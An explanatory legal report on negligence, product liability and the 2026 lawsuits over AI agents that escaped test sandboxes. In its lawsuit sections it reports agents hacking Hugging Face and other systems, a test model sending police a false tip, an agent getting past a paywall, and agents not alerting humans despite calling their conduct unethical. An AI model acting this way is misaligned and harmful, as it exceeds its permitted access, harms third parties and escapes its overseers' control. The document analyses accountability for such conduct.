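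### Can the accident itself prove carelessness?

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Under this principle, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from the accident, though the defendant can answer with a reasonable explanation.

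The traditional version of res ipsa loquitur requires the defendant to have controlled the thing that caused the harm. This requirement is hard to apply to an agent, because the developer controls the model, the operator controls the login, and someone else controls the website. The test in the Restatement (Third) is instead whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because a class of people that includes the defendant was negligent. Ramakrishnan prefers this version for AI.

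Even careful operators' agents make mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent made ten serious errors a year without human checks and two with them. If half of all operators skip the checks, about 83% of serious errors come from careless operators, so it is reasonable to infer carelessness from such an error. If only one operator in ten skips them, the figure falls to 36%. A court would therefore need some idea of how many operators skip the checks before it could infer much from one cancelled booking.

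Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific "malfunction" rule for developers. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could hear the case and find for the claimant without further evidence of carelessness. He defines a malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. He also mentions a stronger rule, under which the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

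His main reason is that such a malfunction is itself strong evidence of carelessness. The developer probably either missed a serious risk that a proper precaution would have revealed, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He therefore thinks the injured person should not have to spend time and money proving more. The rule would also help injured people because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Many independent experts used to work for the leading laboratories, may own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models. An injured person may struggle to find an expert willing to testify.

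One objection is that claimants who need less evidence may investigate less, so the public will learn less about dangerous practices. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He adds that claimants will still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it can win them larger damages. He concedes that the rule would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice.

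The rule is less suited to operators. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, the fault probably lies in how the developer trained or tested it. When an agent cancels the wrong rooms, the cause may be the model, the agency's instructions or the portal. The agency could use the malfunction as evidence against the developer. The hotel would have a stronger case if it showed that the agency gave its agent more power than the agent needed.

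### Do warnings and past incidents put operators on notice?

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known. In *Stokes v GKN*, an English case on employers with special knowledge, the judge also said that employers must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge. A business that runs agents could face a similar expectation, though a travel agency would not have to read research papers on language models.

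Warnings in the product's own instructions are the strongest evidence that an operator had reason to expect trouble. Anthropic tells programmers to use an account with few privileges when an agent needs to log in, and OpenAI advises that agents ask again before they delete data. An operator that used those instructions to set up its agent cannot easily claim otherwise. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is weaker evidence, because it doesn't specify which mistakes to guard against or how.

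A published incident is better evidence that an accident was foreseeable when the two are similar. The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 made it easier to foresee that an agent with a working login might destroy bookings. The blog attack on a matplotlib maintainer two months earlier is weak evidence of that risk, but strong evidence of the risk from agents that publish without review. The intrusions by laboratories' own agents in 2026 gave notice mainly to operators whose agents could break into other systems in the same way.

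Laboratory tests are better evidence of foreseeability against developers than against the businesses and consumers who use their models. Ramakrishnan argues that developers can readily foresee fraud by their models because researchers have already seen models deceive people in test environments. An ordinary business may never have heard of those tests, and a consumer is even less likely to know about them.

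Krook (2026) proposes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that criminal law should hold users strictly liable for "common knowledge risks" when their agents commit crimes. In negligence, common knowledge is already evidence that harm was foreseeable, but the operator can still argue that it took reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan worries that relying on published warnings will make developers less willing to look for risks that the public needs to know about, because their findings could help people sue them.

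Claimants who argue that everyone knows agents make mistakes may also draw attention to their own carelessness. The owners of the burned wharf in *The Wagon Mound* had a reason not to argue that the fire risk was obvious, since their own men had kept welding above the oil. If the hotel argues that any business should expect agents to cancel the wrong bookings, the travel agency can ask why the hotel rented out four of the club's rooms without calling to check.

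## What are the first lawsuits over agents' intrusions testing?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three lawsuits over incidents of this kind followed in California, one by a public-interest law group, one by four advocacy groups and one by the state. None of the plaintiffs claims negligence or seeks compensation for Hugging Face, which has not sued. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in any of the cases, so the allegations remain unproved.

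### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model it had kept for internal use, and names GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved. It describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind the company has found.

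The agents got out of the sandbox weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The dates up to 11 July in this table come from the law group's complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet by this date |
| 26 June | Agents take control of an internal software tool |
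| 5 July | OpenAI takes the tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 10–11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR publish reports |

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the state, and involved hundreds of agents. The law group says there were about 700. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a small foothold to administrative control across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained confidential information, including internal credentials.

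Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI systems and used them to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

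*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw this happening in late May and let the evaluation continue.

### Other incidents

More cases came to light in September, including an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint also lists incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at RubyGems, a library of code that many programmers use. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California alleges that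 some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees are third parties too, and most have probably never dealt with OpenAI.

Anthropic's test model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In another incident, Claude got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

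Hacking law fits some of these incidents better than others. It fits a tip to the police poorly, because anyone can send one without breaking into a computer. An innocent person named in a false tip would have to sue for defamation or negligence instead.

### LASST's suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the CDAFA, California's computer-crime law, in three ways. It says OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused someone or something else to do so, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for certain kinds of harmful code.

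LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to make outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST contrasts this with a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence.

Much of the suit depends on what people at OpenAI knew before July. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It says they disabled safeguards, gave agents tasks that the agents could not solve as intended, and restarted the tests two days after taking the compromised tool offline. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law". LASST also relies on California law that bars defendants from arguing that an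 AI caused the harm autonomously.

LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. It also asks for its lawyers' fees, but not for damages. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, hopes an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

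The order might achieve less than that, because the CDAFA already forbids knowing access without permission. The main effect would be that OpenAI could be in contempt of court if it did this again. OpenAI says it did not intend the July attack and did not know about it at the time. If another intrusion happened the same way, OpenAI could argue that it had not broken an order that covers only "knowingly" accessing computers. An order to keep a live monitor on every test, or to cut the test machines off from the internet, would be easier to enforce, but a judge would first have to decide what safe testing requires.

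OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### Can a group sue if nobody hacked it?

Hugging Face would be the obvious claimant. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that, instead of suing, its chief executive wants $100 million worth of computing power from OpenAI and complete records of what the models did. Whitmer said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, and he attributed that inaction to "structural reasons".

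LASST cannot sue under the CDAFA because the statute gives a civil claim only to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data. It relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows a claim over a business practice that breaks some other law. Since 2004, when voters changed the UCL to stop lawsuits by people who had lost nothing, a private claimant has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. As its loss, LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent on three briefings about the attack instead of on other projects.

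The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to a policy of Aetna, an insurer, on referring patients to doctors outside its network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy and helping members deal with it. The court held that an organisation's staff time can count as lost money or property if the organisation was responding to a threat to its existing mission. Time spent preparing or pursuing the lawsuit does not count.

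LASST can argue that AI safety was its mission before the attack and that its briefings were separate from the lawsuit. OpenAI can reply that the doctors' association was helping members whom the policy affected directly, while LASST was telling people about an event that was already over. Since LASST is a law group, OpenAI may also question whether the briefings were separate from the group's legal work. A court might also worry that if a few briefings are enough, almost any advocacy group could get around the 2004 change.

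Federal courts are stricter about who can sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to gather information and campaign against what the defendant did. That ruling is about a limit on the federal courts, so it does not bind a California court applying state law. LASST therefore has a reasonable argument that it can sue, and a better one than it would have had in federal court.

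On 12 November, the four advocacy groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL, with Whitmer among their lawyers. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a court to halt the development of new models. They face the same requirement, so to succeed against all five companies they will have to connect a loss of their own to each company's conduct. They will also have to persuade a judge to grant a much more drastic order than the one LASST wants.

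### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI organisations on 16 November 2026, also in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the UCL (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 onwards) and on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public authorities to stop a public nuisance. The state does not have to show that it lost money. It asks for an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

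The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. The state says OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

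Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence to the allegation that the attack was foreseeable, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have expected it. The reply may still be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

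In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Traditional examples include polluted water and blocked roads. OpenAI can argue that its agents attacked particular private companies, and that there is nothing left to stop because the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. The state describes the nuisance more broadly, as a continuing practice of unsafe testing that forces everyone connected to the internet to pay for protection. The 80 losses of control support this argument by making the July attack look less like a single accident.

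Earlier nuisance cases support both sides. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a finding of public nuisance against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing that it would harm children. In *Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), however, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against a maker of opioid painkillers, reasoning that nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect than that of the defendants in either case, because it was running these agents itself rather than selling a product for others to use. That makes it more like a factory that leaks chemicals into a river.

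The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove. Under the UCL, the state has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular person relied on them. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim over a company's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. OpenAI's statements about its sandboxes similarly describe internal practices, and the state can compare them with what OpenAI later published about the attack. But because this claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its care, it wouldn't reach a company that tested just as carelessly and promised nothing.

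### Why intent is a problem in hacking law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has raised the problem of intent in testimony to the US Senate. Legislators wrote hacking laws to deal with human intruders, so these laws usually require a guilty state of mind. The CFAA, the federal statute, requires that the defendant accessed a computer "intentionally", and the parts of the CDAFA that LASST relies on require that the defendant acted "knowingly".

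The knowledge requirement caused little trouble with older kinds of automated attack. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the United States. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he meant to access the computers without permission, not that he meant to damage them. Morris had written the program to break in, whereas OpenAI says it never wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Even with California's ban on the autonomy defence, LASST has to prove every element of its claim, including knowledge.

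LASST could do that by showing what employees knew. They had seen agents leave the sandbox in May and had taken the compromised tool offline on 5 July, which shows they knew agents could escape. But LASST may have to prove they knew something more specific, such as that agents were entering other people's computers or were practically certain to do so.

LASST's allegation of wilful blindness is meant to fill this gap. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out. The Court held that recklessness and negligence are not enough. If a California court used the same definition, LASST would need evidence that someone at OpenAI chose not to find out. Taking the tool offline weakens LASST's allegation because it suggests that staff tried to fix the problem but did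 it badly. Restarting the tests two days later helps LASST, particularly if internal messages show that anyone expected another escape.

A bolder argument relies on the agents' own reasoning. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" but did not try to alert a human. If employees had written that, a court would ordinarily treat their knowledge as their employer's. Software is not an employee or a legal agent, so that rule does not apply. A court could still adopt Ayres and Balkin's presumption that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, but the court would then have to hold a company responsible for a state of mind that no person there had. A model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence of why it acted.

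OpenAI would find it harder to deny accessing Hugging Face's computers than Perplexity did to deny accessing Amazon's. Perplexity won its appeal against Amazon because the requests came from its customers' browsers. OpenAI's tests involved no customers, and the agents ran in OpenAI's own environment. If a court treats the agents as tools, OpenAI is the only party that could have been using them.

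### What a negligence claim by Hugging Face would look like

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable laboratory would have taken a precaution that OpenAI left out, and that this precaution would probably have prevented the harm. It would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about or wanted the attack.

Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence of carelessness, much of it from OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI can answer that it needed to disable some safeguards, because a test of hacking ability is of little use if the model refuses to hack. Under the Hand formula, making the test less useful is a real burden, but it mainly justifies removing safeguards that make a model refuse. A monitor that alerts staff when an agent leaves the sandbox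 would not stop the agent from attempting the test, so OpenAI would have to explain why it could not keep one running.

Causation and foreseeability also seem to favour Hugging Face. OpenAI has accepted that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. Anyone who tests a model's ability to break into computers, with safeguards disabled, can foresee that it may break into a computer outside the test. It does not matter that nobody predicted the exact route.

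In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have difficulty showing that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, and the losses Hugging Face could claim would mostly be the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems. If the servers still worked afterwards, OpenAI could argue that these losses were purely financial, and California courts usually refuse to compensate such losses in negligence. The exception in *J'Aire* concerns a transaction meant to benefit the claimant, and OpenAI's tests were not meant to benefit Hugging Face.

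Hugging Face could reply that the reason for the rule doesn't apply to it. Unlike the businesses in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, it is easy to separate from everyone else who was affected, because the agents entered its systems. A court could therefore distinguish its claim from those of customers who found the site less useful that week. That distinction would hurt LASST, whose only loss is the time its staff spent reacting to an attack on someone else.

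Hugging Face might have a stronger claim for breach of contract. OpenAI publishes some of its models on Hugging Face's website, so it has probably accepted the site's terms. If those terms forbid intrusions and cover agents that OpenAI runs, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness or intent. It would still have to persuade a court that terms written for a customer's ordinary use of the site apply to an accident in that customer's laboratory.

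### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC is investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers. By 30 September 2026 it had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as Bot Mutiny notes. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). These demands are for gathering evidence and do not mean that the FTC has found a violation. It may close the inquiry, negotiate a settlement or bring a case.

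The FTC can act against an unfair business practice without proving that the company meant to harm anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. This test is close to the weighing in the Hand formula, but the FTC does not have to show that the company owed a particular victim a duty of care. But the injury must be to consumers, and the clearest victim in July was a business, so the FTC may find it easier to act over exposed personal data or misleading assurances about safety.

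On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The request is part of a lawsuit the state filed in June.

### What the cases can tell ordinary operators

OpenAI built the models, ran the agents, chose the tests and switched off the safeguards, so the courts in these cases do not need to decide how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate business that runs its product. That question would be a central issue if the travel agency in the booking example were sued, because the agency bought its agent from a supplier and cannot see how the model works.

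OpenAI also knew far more than an ordinary operator. It was testing for hacking ability and had seen agents leave the sandbox. A travel agency that sets up an agent to manage hotel bookings has much less reason to expect it to break into another company's servers. If a court finds that OpenAI should have foreseen the July attack, that won't necessarily mean the agency should have foreseen one.

The allegations about May to July are more useful to other operators. Suppose the travel agency finds on 5 July that its agent has been logging in to the hotel portal with another agency's password. It changes the agent's instructions and restarts it on 7 July without finding out how the agent got the password, and the agent does the same thing on 10 July. The hotel could argue, as LASST does about OpenAI, that the agency knew enough to be responsible for the second intrusion. Even if these facts didn't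 prove the knowledge that hacking law requires, they would be strong evidence of carelessness.

A ruling on what it means to "cause" access under the CDAFA could also affect ordinary operators in California. If someone causes access by starting an agent they know has entered forbidden systems before, the portal company might have a hacking claim against the agency in this example. If LASST must instead show that someone knew about the particular intrusion, few operators will be liable under that law for accidents, however careless they were.

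The cases may end without answering these questions. The judge could dismiss LASST's suit because LASST lost no money or property, without considering what OpenAI did. The state could accept a settlement in which OpenAI pays a penalty and admits nothing. Even a full judgment from the San Francisco court would not bind other courts unless an appeals court adopted the same reasoning in a published decision.

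A victory for LASST would also be of limited use to someone who wants compensation. If the travel agency and the hotel were in California, the hotel could easily show that it lost money, as the UCL requires, because six of its rooms stood empty. But a private claimant under the UCL can obtain only an injunction and the return of money or property that the defendant took from the claimant. The agency never received the £1,440 that the hotel lost, so the court could order the agency to change how it runs its agent but not to pay for the rooms.

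## When is the developer liable, and should anyone be liable without fault?

A developer that carelessly designs, tests or describes an agent can be liable for harm the agent does. Under product liability law, a developer can sometimes be liable for a defective agent even if the developer was careful. Both kinds of claim mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so they rarely help someone who has lost only money. Removing the need to prove fault would help that person only if the new rule also covered financial loss.

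American courts have few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties that might have to pay: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

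### How courts divide a loss

An analysis from the California Legislature gives a simple case of developer negligence. A company sells AI navigation software without testing it on foreseeable conditions such as road closures, and a pedestrian is injured. The company owes a duty to the general public, and a reasonable developer would have tested for closures, so the pedestrian could win. The claim is simple because the injury is bodily.

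Suppose a court decides that both the travel agency and its agent's developer owed the hotel a duty and were careless, and that the hotel should have phoned the walking club before letting its rooms. The court might divide the blame like this:

| Who | Share of the blame | Share of the £1,440 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 60% | £864 |
| Developer | 30% | £432 |
| Hotel | 10% | £144 |

The hotel bears £144 of the loss because it was partly at fault, a rule called contributory negligence in England and comparative fault in the United States. In England it can collect the other £1,296 from either company, and if the agency pays it all, the agency can recover £432 from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Some American states have a similar rule, called joint and several liability. If the developer is bankrupt, the hotel still gets £1,296 from the agency in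 England, but in a state such as Florida, where each company owes only its own share, it gets only the agency's £864.

An operator can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim for the same damage. If the developer owed the hotel no duty, the agency has to pay the whole £1,296 and can recover money from the developer only under their contract. The agency may have a better claim against the portal company, because the English Act also covers liability under a contract, and the portal company may have broken its contract with the hotel.

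### What a contract can shift

A contract between the operator and the developer can change how they split the loss, but it doesn't reduce what the hotel can claim. Suppose the agency's contract limits the developer's liability, including any contribution, to £300. After paying the hotel £1,296, the agency recovers £300 from the developer instead of £432 and bears £996 itself. If the hotel sues the developer directly, the limit doesn't apply, because the hotel never agreed to it.

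A developer can also require the operator to indemnify it, that is, to repay whatever the developer has to pay others. The agency could then bear the full £1,296 even if the hotel had sued only the developer. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms, and a small agency has little chance of negotiating a better one.

The lawyers in IMDA's working group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all the risk. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, recommends that Congress make those responsible jointly and severally liable and consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities. But a ban on all such terms would rule out some useful ones. The agency chooses which logins its agent receives, so a term that makes the agency pay for harm from a badly chosen login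 puts the cost on the company that can most easily prevent that harm.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Liability insurance pays what the operator legally owes, up to the policy's limit. If the hotel loses its case because the agency owed it no duty, the agency's insurer pays the hotel nothing.

A standard American general liability policy covers bodily injury, damage to tangible property, and a list of other wrongs that includes defamation. Its usual wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. So the policy probably wouldn't cover the hotel's lost income from empty rooms or a deleted database, even if it never mentioned AI. An operator that wants cover for other people's financial losses usually needs professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance.

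Insurers have also begun to exclude AI expressly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove general liability cover for harm arising from generative AI. One clause removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for professional and directors' liability policies, that applies to almost any use of AI. These clauses apply only where an insurer adds them to a policy, so two travel agencies using the same AI agent may have different cover.

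Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began selling liability cover for AI failures with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a business that audits agents against a safety standard and insures them. If an insurer inspects logins and approval steps before setting a price, the operator has a reason to improve them well before any court requires it.

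In the UK, the victim can claim directly against an insolvent operator's insurer under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010. The insurer can still rely on an AI exclusion in the policy, so the victim may go uncompensated because of a term they never saw.

### When an agent is a defective product

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, unsafe designs, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. In design cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, a test close to the Hand formula.

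Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a companion chatbot after her son died by suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled.

The hotel would gain little even if every court treated agents as products. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a claimant can recover financial loss only if it results from harm to a person or to the claimant's own property. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. It imposes strict liability for injury and for damage to private property, and it applies to "goods", which may not include software delivered over the internet.

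### The EU's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. As IMDA notes, the directive covers AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, and courts may have to decide which date counts for an agent whose developer updates it every few weeks.

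A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can take into account the product's ability to learn after release. A developer can't defend itself by saying the defect appeared after release if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply a security update that it controlled.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. For example, if an agent wipes a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim the cost of recovering them. Only human beings can claim, and according to the preamble, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. The hotel and the walking club's organiser would therefore get no compensation under the directive.

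A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive removes much of the difficulty of doing so when a model is opaque. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply with that order, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

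An operator is not usually liable under the directive, which is aimed at manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. But an operator becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product-safety rules don't set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the maker's risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A travel agency that writes instructions for its agent and connects it to booking portals is using it as the maker expected. A clinic that retrains an AI office assistant to adjust patients' medication has probably become a manufacturer.

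The directive makes everyone liable under it jointly and severally liable, and no contract can limit what the injured person may claim. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. They generally can't adopt stricter or weaker rules, but they can decide under certain conditions whether a developer must pay for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so a victim in a state that misses the deadline may have to sue under older national law until the new law is in place.

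In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims against developers and operators. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims against operators still depend on each country's law. The country would matter a great deal for the hotel, because French law has no special restriction on claims for financial loss caused by fault, while German law, like English law, usually requires damage to something such as the body or property.

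### Three American proposals

Members of the US Congress have put forward three proposals on developers' liability. All three would make developers easier to sue, but they treat operators very differently.

| Proposal | Who is liable, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for carelessness or for an unreasonably dangerous defect; deployers mainly if they modify or deliberately misuse the system | In the Senate since 29 September 2025 |
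| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack, with a separate test for each | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |

None of the three is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses unless someone reintroduces it. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act doesn't settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

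#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley and referred to the Judiciary Committee, would treat AI systems as products. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express promises. They would also be strictly liable for a system in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would struggle to argue that a surprising action was not part of its design.

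For people harmed by web agents, the most important part of the bill is its definition of harm, which includes "financial or reputational injury". That would remove the main obstacle in the booking example. The hotel might still be unable to sue, because the enforcement section lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals bring claims but does not mention companies. This may be a drafting mistake, since other parts of the bill refer to harm to businesses. The walking club's members could sue as individuals.

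Deployers would face little liability under the bill. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, but using the system as the developer intended counts as neither. A travel agency that carelessly gave an ordinary booking agent a login with too much access would therefore face little risk under the bill, and the hotel would have to sue it under state negligence law. If the agency was named in a claim under the bill, the court would have to dismiss it at its request, provided the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the agency could have to pay in its place, with a right to try to recover the money.

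Two parts of the bill's drafting could cause trouble. The definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" an AI system, so a business that buys its agent outright might count as one. Where both developer and deployer are at fault, the bill makes them jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means that each can be made to pay for all the harm, so a court would have to decide whether each is liable for all of it or only for the portion they caused.

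Under the bill, contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer would be unenforceable. The bill would apply to any lawsuit started after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Developers could then be liable for products they had designed and priced under the old rules.

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

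Hawley's other bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. His 1 October press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said it would hold operators and developers liable for hacking incidents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced.

According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the CFAA and set different tests for operators and developers. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

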